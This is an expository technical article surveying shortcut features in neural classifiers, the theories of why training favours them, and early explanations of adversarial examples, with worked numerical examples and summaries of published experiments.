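# Shortcut features in machine learners and how they can be exploited

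## What a shortcut feature is

A shortcut feature is a property of an input that predicts the right answer in a learner's training data but that the task's designer did not intend the learner to use. A learner that relies on one does well while conditions stay the same and can fail badly when they change. Machine learning is especially prone to the problem because ordinary training scores only the answers. Researchers also describe the problem as spurious correlation, dataset bias or Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces.

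*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simple example from animals. Rats learned a complex maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle differences in the colour of its walls, but they were actually smelling the paint. Their success had been surprising because rats, though not colour-blind, separate nearby wavelengths poorly compared with humans, as *Conserved visual capacity of rats under red light* notes. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the rats' apparent skill with colour disappeared. The story is an anecdote, not a published experiment. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues report that Nicholas Rawlins told it to one of them in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019; The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular article on the same work, places it in a laboratory at Oxford. It still illustrates the problem, because the experimenters wanted to measure colour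 vision but a rat could score just as well by smelling the paint.

### Classifiers, labels and training

Most research on machine shortcuts concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one of a fixed set of categories. To build one, developers usually collect many inputs, each paired with the right answer, called its label. A feature is any function of the input that could help to predict the label, such as how furry an animal looks, how green the lower half of the picture is, or the value of one pixel. A core feature is one that the designer intends the classifier to use.

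The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which contain many adjustable values called parameters. The training loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss measures how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes this gradient and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Attackers usually find their perturbations by holding the parameters fixed and computing the gradient with respect to a picture's pixels instead. This gradient shows which small changes to the picture would raise the loss fastest.

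The training procedure does not specify how to solve the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that a network learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. If most waterbirds in the training pictures sit in front of water, the network can also lower its loss by using the background.

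### Rules that pass the standard test

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on the standard test but fail under changed conditions. The standard test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Data that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution (o.o.d.).

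The i.i.d. and o.o.d. tests sort decision rules into nested sets. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new i.i.d. data, which is overfitting. Shortcuts pass the i.i.d. test but fail the o.o.d. test, while the intended solution passes both.

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the stars and moons moved elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the original data equally well: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). No amount of i.i.d. testing can distinguish these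 rules. Which shortcuts are possible also depends on the learner. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position in the image, could not have used location.

The remedy in the toy case was to break the link between location and category, and researchers still use the same design. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into actions. During training, task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with cue B. The paper then pairs the instruction for task A with cue B. A policy that has learned the intended rule carries out task A, while one that has learned the shortcut follows the cue and attempts task B.

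Such links between a shortcut feature and a label have different origins. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would still contain that correlation, which Steinmann and colleagues call world-induced. Other correlations are sampling-induced. If one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures in a collection and nobody signs the landbird pictures, the signature predicts the label only in that collection. Someone can also create a planted shortcut by adding a pattern on purpose.

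### Usefulness and robustness

Besides changes in the world or in data collection, researchers study small changes that an adversary makes to the input itself. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within a set limit so that a model gives a wrong answer or one the adversary chose. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Often it caps how much any one pixel value may change (an ℓ∞ budget). Sometimes it caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (an ℓ2 budget).

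Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this line of research its central definitions. They consider a task with two classes. The input is x, and the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature f turns the input into a number f(x), rescaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. The feature is ρ-useful if

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ greater than zero.

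E stands for the average over the data. The product y f(x) is positive when f(x) has the same sign as the label y and negative when the signs differ, so the average measures how strongly the feature correlates with the label. If f(x) is always +1 or −1 and matches the label nine times in ten, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the feature is 0.8-useful.

The second definition brings in the adversary. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if

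E[min over allowed δ of y f(x+δ)] ≥ γ.

Here δ is the change to the input, and "allowed" means within the budget. The minimum is inside the average, so the adversary picks the most damaging δ separately for each input. A feature is useful but non-robust if it predicts the label on ordinary inputs but this second average is below zero, which means that under attack the feature points to the wrong label on average.

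For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times a measure of the feature's sensitivity. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives this formula. A feature with usefulness 0.8 has a robust usefulness of 0.7 if the budget allows an adversary to shift its value by 0.1, and −0.7 if the budget allows a shift of 1.5.

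The ordinary training loss does not take the second definition into account, so learning any useful feature can lower the loss, whether or not the feature is robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist largely for this reason, and they support the claim by training networks on deliberately relabelled images. This would also explain transfer, in which a perturbation built against one model works on a different model (or on a person). Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features misleads both.

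In adversarial training, the developer first finds, for each training input, an allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Features that an adversary can reverse no longer help lower the loss, so the network comes to rely on them less.

Goh showed that the definitions can count a feature as useful and non-robust even when all of its predictive value comes from a robust part. This can happen when a robust, useful feature is mixed with a non-robust, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this point about the definitions but replied that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results. They left a precise definition that excludes such mixtures for later work.

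### Why a shortcut need not be non-robust

Being a shortcut and being non-robust are different properties, and a feature can have either without the other.

| Feature | Is it a shortcut? | Is it non-robust? | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of a bird, for naming the bird | No, it is a core feature | No | Hiding the bird |
| A hospital's metal token on a chest X-ray, for diagnosing pneumonia | Yes | No, it stays visible under pixel noise | Scans from another hospital |
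| A faint texture that truly belongs to an animal's coat | No, it goes with the animal everywhere | Yes | A small perturbation aimed at it |
| Faint noise from one scanner that happened to serve sicker patients | Yes | Yes | Another scanner, or a small perturbation |

The scanner example is invented, but the token example comes from a real pneumonia classifier. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested that classifier across hospitals. The table describes only the features themselves. A network's detector for a visible token may still be brittle.

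Adversarial training does not fix both properties, as it should if they were the same. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, examined twenty adversarially trained image classifiers. One test used images of objects on new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from pictures chosen at random. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet50 by 9.7% in relative terms, and that of a ResNet50 with ℓ2 adversarial training by 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained models and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained models depended on the background more than their standard counterparts did.

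An adversary can concentrate its whole ℓ2 budget on the object if the network uses only the object, but has to spread that budget more thinly if the network also uses the background. In a further experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a shortcut feature to small photographs, a slight red or green tint that helped to predict the class. Networks trained on these pictures became more accurate under attack, provided that the tint was still there at test time.

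This tendency does not always hold. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a shortcut feature when its correlation with the label is moderate. The same can happen when the correlation is very strong, if the core feature is easier to separate than the shortcut. These exceptions may also occur with photographs, but the paper's evidence comes from linear classifiers and synthetic data and does not show that they do.

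### The dispute over definition

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a feature a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three definitions in use. The first defines a shortcut as a feature that works on i.i.d. data but fails when the distribution shifts. The causal definition is a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal. The robustness definition includes any feature that an adversary can easily break.

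The causal definition is standard in statistics, but machine learning researchers rarely use it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 (4%). Other objections to a correlation were far more common: that it fails to generalize (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is not what a human would use (18%). Many papers gave more than one. Neglecting the causal definition makes some sense, because a correlation that is spurious by that definition may still be useful for prediction. The tides and the brightness of the night sky rise and fall together because the moon's phase drives both. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

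The robustness definition excludes the hospital token in the table above, which is one of the clearest shortcuts anyone has found. Its defenders can reply that if an adversarial attack counts as a change of conditions, then every non-robust feature fails under changed conditions. Geirhos and colleagues treat such an attack as a worst-case out-of-distribution test. The disagreement is about which changes should count. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify this, and that no rule can hold up under every possible change.

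Li and colleagues propose that a shortcut is a feature that is both easy to learn and misleading. Their formal version compares two features, such as the colour of a handwritten digit and the digit itself, where the digit decides the label. It uses pairs of images that differ in colour but share a label, and pairs that share a colour but differ in label. A classifier that uses only colour separates the images in every pair of the first kind and groups together those in every pair of the second, which gives it the maximum shortcut bias of 1. A classifier that uses only the digit scores 0. This score measures misplaced reliance well, but it does not include ease of learning, and there is reason to doubt that ease of learning belongs in the definition. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a test on bird pictures in which a network learned one shortcut faster than the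 true label and another more slowly.

Even definitions that look alike can conflict. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires a spurious feature to add information about the label beyond what the core feature supplies during training, but not after deployment. Moayeri and colleagues, however, assume in their theory that spurious features add nothing once the core features are known. In the stars and moons data set, shape fully determines the label, so location adds no further information, and this textbook example of a shortcut would not qualify under the 2026 definition.

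Steinmann and colleagues define shortcuts relative to a task, which seems the most workable approach. A correlation is spurious if it involves a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong the correlation is, and a shortcut occurs when a model relies on that correlation. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut. The drawback is that no one can identify a shortcut from the data alone, because someone has to state what the task is.

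### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theoretical result shows that a certain kind of learner, trained on a certain kind of data, must come to favour some feature. How widely the result applies depends on its assumptions, which are often restrictive. For example, the theorem of Moayeri and colleagues concerns linear models in which core and spurious features are cleanly separate, which is seldom true of photographs.

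Experiments on networks can change one feature and leave the rest alone, as the crossed instructions do for robots. Such experiments give strong evidence that a particular model relies on a particular feature, but they don't show how often such reliance arises in ordinary use. A successful adversarial attack is weaker evidence, because some perturbations exploit weaknesses in one particular set of parameters rather than any feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs.

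Systems in use can show that shortcuts arise without anyone planting them and that the usual tests miss them. But two hospitals differ in their patients, machines and record-keeping all at once, so when accuracy drops from one to the other, it is rarely clear which feature is responsible.

Experiments on people often use a forced choice, where participants must pick from a fixed set of answers. Chance performance is then known, so even a small shift away from it can count as evidence that an altered image had an effect. Inferring similar processes from similar answers is harder. Geirhos and colleagues warn against assuming that a network uses a human strategy because it performs like a human, and the same caution applies when people and networks make the same mistake.

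## Theories of why training favours shortcuts

Gradient descent can learn an easy feature before a better one, even when the model is just a weighted sum of two numbers. A small example shows how this happens and why it cannot fully explain why training favours shortcuts.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, β_c y and β_s a. The first is the core feature, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and β_c sets the scale. The second is the shortcut, where a equals y with probability α and −y otherwise, and β_s sets the scale. With β_c = 1, β_s = 3 and α = 0.9, the core feature always matches the label's sign, while the shortcut matches it 90% of the time but has three times the magnitude.

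The learner multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get its output f(x). Both weights start at zero, and the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², averaged over the data. Because every output is zero at first, one gradient step of size η raises each weight by η times the average product of its input and the label. For the core feature that average is 1. For the shortcut it is β_s(2α − 1) = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The output after one step is therefore

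f(x) = η(y + 7.2a).

The factor is 7.2 rather than 2.4 because the shortcut's scale affects both the weight and the input it multiplies. On an example where the shortcut indicates the wrong label, a = −y, so the output is η(1 − 7.2)y = −6.2ηy, which has the wrong sign. After one step, the less reliable feature determines the output's sign whenever β_s²(2α − 1) is greater than β_c².

The shortcut's head start does not last, because the loss has a single minimum, with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut. If η is 0.1, the learner classifies the misleading examples correctly from the sixteenth step onwards, and with further training the shortcut's weight shrinks to zero. A head start alone therefore cannot explain why a fully trained network still relies on a shortcut. Something must also stop or distort the later learning, and the theories differ mainly over what that is.

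Noise is one possible reason that training favours shortcuts. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to both inputs changes the weights that minimise the loss to about 0.30 and 0.17. The average output on a misleading example is then about −0.21y, so the learner gets such examples wrong even after full convergence. This happens because using the shortcut lowers the average loss when the core feature is noisy, not because of gradient descent.

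The head start also appears outside this example. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for very wide networks on idealised data. If β^s(2α − 1) > β^c, where the βs are abstract feature strengths (in the worked example, the squared scales 9 and 1), there is a period early in training when the expected loss is lower than a coin flip's on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, and higher on the rest. They also trained a ResNet50 image classifier on Waterbirds, a standard data set in which 95% of the training birds appear against a matching background. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone.

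### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks' preference for simple rules has drawbacks, although the usual view at the time was that it helps them generalise. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single cut separates the two classes. In a "five-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

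Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise). The data contain a linear feature and a three-slab feature, each of which predicts the label perfectly, plus many coordinates of noise. After a constant number of training steps, the test error is close to zero, and the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The slab weights have hardly changed.

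In experiments, Shah and colleagues gave networks one linear feature and 249 five-slab features. Performance fell to chance when they scrambled the linear feature but didn't change when they scrambled all the others. They also stacked a picture of a handwritten zero or one on top of a picture of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone.

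In those tests the simple feature was as good as the others. In another test the linear feature was worse, because it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several seven-slab features could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data, though they reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed it. With it present, their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they must have memorised most of the examples the linear feature got wrong instead of learning a slab feature. This is strong evidence that an easy feature can displace a better one, but the data was built with an unusually sharp contrast between simple and complex features, and the result doesn't explain why the learning stopped.

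### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for one possible reason that training favours shortcuts, which is that the most frequent features in a class leave too little gradient for the rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

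With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is y f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. Each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is 0 but less than 0.01 when m is 5. Once a shortcut has given most examples a large margin, those examples hardly change the parameters, even though they also contain the core feature.

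Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes that there are two classes, that the two features occur partly in the same examples, and that the network is so wide that its output is effectively linear in its parameters. A "feature" here is a direction in the network's response to the data, which need not match anything a person would name.

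They illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed the data. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned a straight boundary very close to the points. Longer training and the usual regularisers did not change this.

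The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which according to the theory lets each feature develop independently. In one test, the task was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

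A second test used coloured digits. When the link between colour and label reversed at test time, ordinary training scored 23.7% and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues caution that they tuned every method on the test conditions. It is also hard to treat this as a case of an easy feature beating a better one, because colour was the better feature in the training data. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict only 75% of them, while colour predicted 80% in one half of the data and 90% in the other.

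### Predictivity and availability

To show that a network relies too heavily on a feature, researchers have to separate how well the feature predicts the label from how easy it is to use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature's sign matches the label. They varied availability by amplifying a feature's contribution to the input or by passing the feature through random nonlinear layers that make it harder to recover. Their measure of shortcut bias subtracts a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on the feature from the network's, so it excludes the kind of reliance that noise justifies in the worked example.

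In experiments on synthetic data, the core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature was amplified. Networks could also rely too heavily on a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time if it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, and deeper networks did so more. Linear networks showed relatively little bias towards the amplified feature, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

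Hermann and colleagues support this with theorems about very wide two-layer networks, on data with almost no spread within each class. In a linear network, the trained predictor is equally sensitive to both features whatever their scales. This is consistent with the worked example, where scale mattered early in training but not at the end. In a ReLU network, the predictor is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. It is therefore more sensitive to the more available of two equally predictive features, and enough amplification can make it more sensitive to a less predictive one. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The difference in sensitivity is zero for the first eight derivatives of their measure and appears only at the ninth, and the proof replaces the true ReLU formula with a quadratic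 approximation.

The tests on images are more persuasive. In one, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and ResNet18 was biased towards the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. The background influenced the networks more than it would influence an optimal classifier. Accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed its colour. Features therefore seem to be more available when they fill more of the image, which may also help to explain why classifiers rely on texture.

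### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The wide-network results above rest on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training. Researchers can then split what the network learns into patterns of output over the data, called eigenfunctions, and the network fits those with larger eigenvalues faster. The worked example has two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 9.7 and 0.34, so the learner fits the first almost 30 times as fast as the second. The first pattern weights the shortcut input 3.6 times as heavily as the core input.

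*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* applies this to linear networks. The paper assumes that the data form Gaussian clusters and that most examples fall in clusters that share the shortcut. Larger clusters then produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

The paper's second result concerns what remains after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and the loss is squared error, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has size

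π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²).

Here π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. If ‖μ_k‖ and V are both 1, a cluster with 40% of the data gets a weight of 0.29 and one with 10% gets 0.09. If V is zero, both get a weight of 1, however unequal their sizes. Imbalance has a lasting effect only when the data are noisy, as in the noisy version of the worked example.

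This challenges gradient starvation as a complete explanation. If training favoured shortcuts only because cross-entropy rewards large margins, a strong enough penalty on large outputs should remove the preference. The paper proves that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one that squared error would give, which still favours the larger clusters. Spectral decoupling can still help, as the results on blond men suggest, but it cannot remove this preference for larger clusters.

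To test the theory on photographs, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network's kernel matched the shortcut labels more closely than the true ones. But the researchers had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so the test shows that the kernel fits what the network learned and could not have shown that the network learned something else. The theory also has a gap, which the researchers acknowledge. A larger scale raises a feature's eigenvalue but lowers its final weight. In the noise-free worked example, the top eigenfunction consists mostly of the shortcut, yet the shortcut's final weight is zero.

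### A proof for a network that learns its own features

A fixed kernel is a strong assumption, because ordinary networks change their internal features as they train. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* and analyse a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh batches of examples, using cross-entropy loss.

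Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in most examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

In the proof, training begins with a very short phase in which each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR feature also grows, but one term in its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, so it falls far behind. By the long final phase, the network already classifies by the shortcut, so most examples have large margins and little effect on the parameter updates. This suppresses the XOR feature exponentially.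 Gradient starvation works in much the same way, but this proof covers a network that learns its own features.

After enough training that the network would have learned XOR if there were no shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. The theorem applies only when the minority's share of the data shrinks faster than 1/log d, which makes counterexamples vanishingly rare. It does not cover longer training.

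Simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the outcome changes when the minority's share stays fixed and is large enough. With d = 100, several hidden units learned XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. A simplified calculation for one hidden unit implies that XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut for any fixed minority share q, and that it grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q). That rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do. If the calculation carries over to whole networks, a scarcity of counterexamples delays learning of the core feature, perhaps for longer than anyone trains, but does not prevent it.

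### Compression and the amount of data

The theories so far follow training step by step. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead ask which rule gives the shortest description of the training labels. The total length has two parts:

bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule.

A simple rule takes few bits to describe, but if it predicts poorly, it leaves more bits to encode per training label, so the total description grows faster with the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while the core rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.25. The shortcut gives the shorter total description with fewer than 4,000 examples, and the core rule does with more.

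More data therefore helps if the core rule is complex and the shortcut is simple but less accurate. It can also do harm if a shortcut is complex and predicts well in the training environments but fails elsewhere. The predictive gain from such a shortcut outweighs its description length only when there is enough data. Marty and colleagues conclude that a network can rely on simple shortcuts when data is scarce, on the core feature over a middle range of data sizes, and on complex shortcuts above that range.

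Experiments with handwritten digits tested a simple shortcut and a complex one. The simple shortcut was colour. The complex one was a watermark hidden in the last column of pixels, drawn from a different bank of patterns for each environment. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on digit shape in one experiment, and from digit shape to watermarks in the other. Across many settings, the data sizes at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks switched.

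That is an impressive fit, but the predictions themselves relied on neural networks, because Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length from how quickly a network learned that feature alone. So they showed that learning speed on isolated features predicts which feature a network will use when several are present. They also assumed that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but real networks shifted gradually and mixed features near the switch.

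The compression account does not consider the path that training takes, and on this point it conflicts with other results. In the 95% experiment of Shah and colleagues, networks had enough data to learn the perfect features in isolation but still did not use them. In one version of the XOR theorem, the network fails to learn XOR even with far more data than XOR alone requires. A defender of the compression account could reply that the networks in the first case would switch to the perfect features if given even more data. The second case is harder to answer, because a network that has not finished learning may not have found the shortest description.

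### When imbalance helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a setting where balancing the data so that the shortcut predicted nothing was the worst choice, even though it is the obvious remedy if shortcuts hinder learning of the core feature. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to say whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. A run succeeded if, at some checkpoint, the network was right on all 2,048 test sequences where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

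| Share of training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs succeeded | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang explain the right-hand column by shortcut saturation. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the network learns it quickly and its loss on those examples falls almost to zero, so they contribute little to the gradient. The remaining 10% still have a large loss. By the end of training, their gradient in the two-layer networks was on average about 17 times as large as the majority's. In the earlier theories, the vanishing gradient leaves too little signal to learn the core feature, but here it means that the counterexamples determine most of each update. The one-layer networks had a similar gradient imbalance, about 9 to 1, but kept using the shortcut. Chou and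 Hoang suggest that a second layer lets the network learn the true rule without first giving up the shortcut.

The shortcut carries no information at 50%, so the network failed there because it did not learn the sum rule, not because the shortcut misled it. The experiment therefore suggests that a shortcut can help a network learn a rule that is too hard to find directly. It does not show that balancing makes shortcut reliance worse.

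Imbalance helped on all four main tasks, including two with three possible labels, but depth did not help on every task. On one of the three-label tasks, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%. With stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 15 of 21 successful runs later fell back towards the shortcut. The evidence for saturation is correlational, since Chou and Hoang did not alter the gradients directly to see whether the outcome changed.

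### Disagreements and the step to large networks

The theories reach different conclusions about linear networks, mostly because their assumptions differ. Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias towards available features, while the eigenfunction paper proves that they favour shortcuts even after convergence. Hermann and colleagues vary the features' scale and let the spread within each class shrink towards zero, so the core feature and the shortcut almost never conflict in the data. The eigenfunction paper keeps the spread and varies the size of the clusters. Noisy and unbalanced data are enough to make a linear network favour shortcuts, and nonlinearity adds to the bias.

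The findings on depth are harder to reconcile. Greater depth increased shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments but helped networks escape the shortcut on some of Chou and Hoang's tasks. The results may differ because the core feature was unreliable in the first case and exact in the second, but no one has tested this.

Researchers also disagree over whether a trained network lacks the core feature or merely gives it less weight than the shortcut. This matters because one popular remedy, retraining only the last layer, can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the core feature. Shah and colleagues found networks whose outputs did not respond to the complex features at all. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, when the minority was large enough, separate groups of hidden units represented the shortcut and the core feature, as last-layer retraining requires. The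 share of counterexamples in the training data may determine which case applies.

The largest networks trained to test these theories are image classifiers such as ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and the only transformers have one or two layers. The early advantage of shortcuts is the finding most likely to hold in larger networks, because it appears in wide-network theory, in the XOR proof and in ResNet50 trained on photographs. Whether the shortcut then persists depends on noise, the share of counterexamples, the amount of data and the length of training, and the theories disagree on how these factors combine.

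Large models are also usually pretrained on broad data, which most of the theorems leave out. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, so a network needs fewer examples of the new task to adopt the core feature. That is plausible, but the evidence so far does not show that pretraining removes the preference for shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues found the same sensitivity to backgrounds in classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of bird pictures that CLIP, a much more broadly trained model, represents as similar mainly because their backgrounds match. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

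## Theories of why a small change to the input is enough

The theories discussed so far concern which features a network learns, not why a change too small for people to notice can alter its answer. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the arithmetic of large inputs, the geometry of the data and the way networks store features.

### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, suspected that the networks were so nonlinear that almost every image had misclassified images close to it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

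A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its input values, w·x, and the sign of the score decides the class. If an adversary adds a change η to the input, the score moves by w·η. When each value can change by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and weights of average size m, this moves the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each value stays the same for larger images.

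A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale. Changing one value moves the score by only 0.0003, but changing all of them in the harmful direction moves it by

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel. The average movement is zero and its standard deviation is √150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12. The movement from aligned changes is therefore about 388 times as large as a typical random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of values. This explains how a classifier can ignore ordinary noise and still fail against a perturbation of the same size, and it suggests that training on noisy images should give little protection. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained with random noise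 still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The 89.4% figure supports the theory because the attack was a single step that would be optimal only against a linear model. The theory's explanation of transfer is that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial digits built against one network. When a plain linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the network 84.6% of the time. A strongly nonlinear model did so 54.3% of the time.

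### Whether high dimension is enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the ordinary score w·x can also grow with n. If extra pixels increase the score and the adversary's effect on it by the same factor, they don't make the classifier easier to fool. To test this, they enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

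They also showed that linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples, by constructing a high-dimensional problem that has none. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly, so an adversary has to turn the right half grey to change the classification, which anyone can see.

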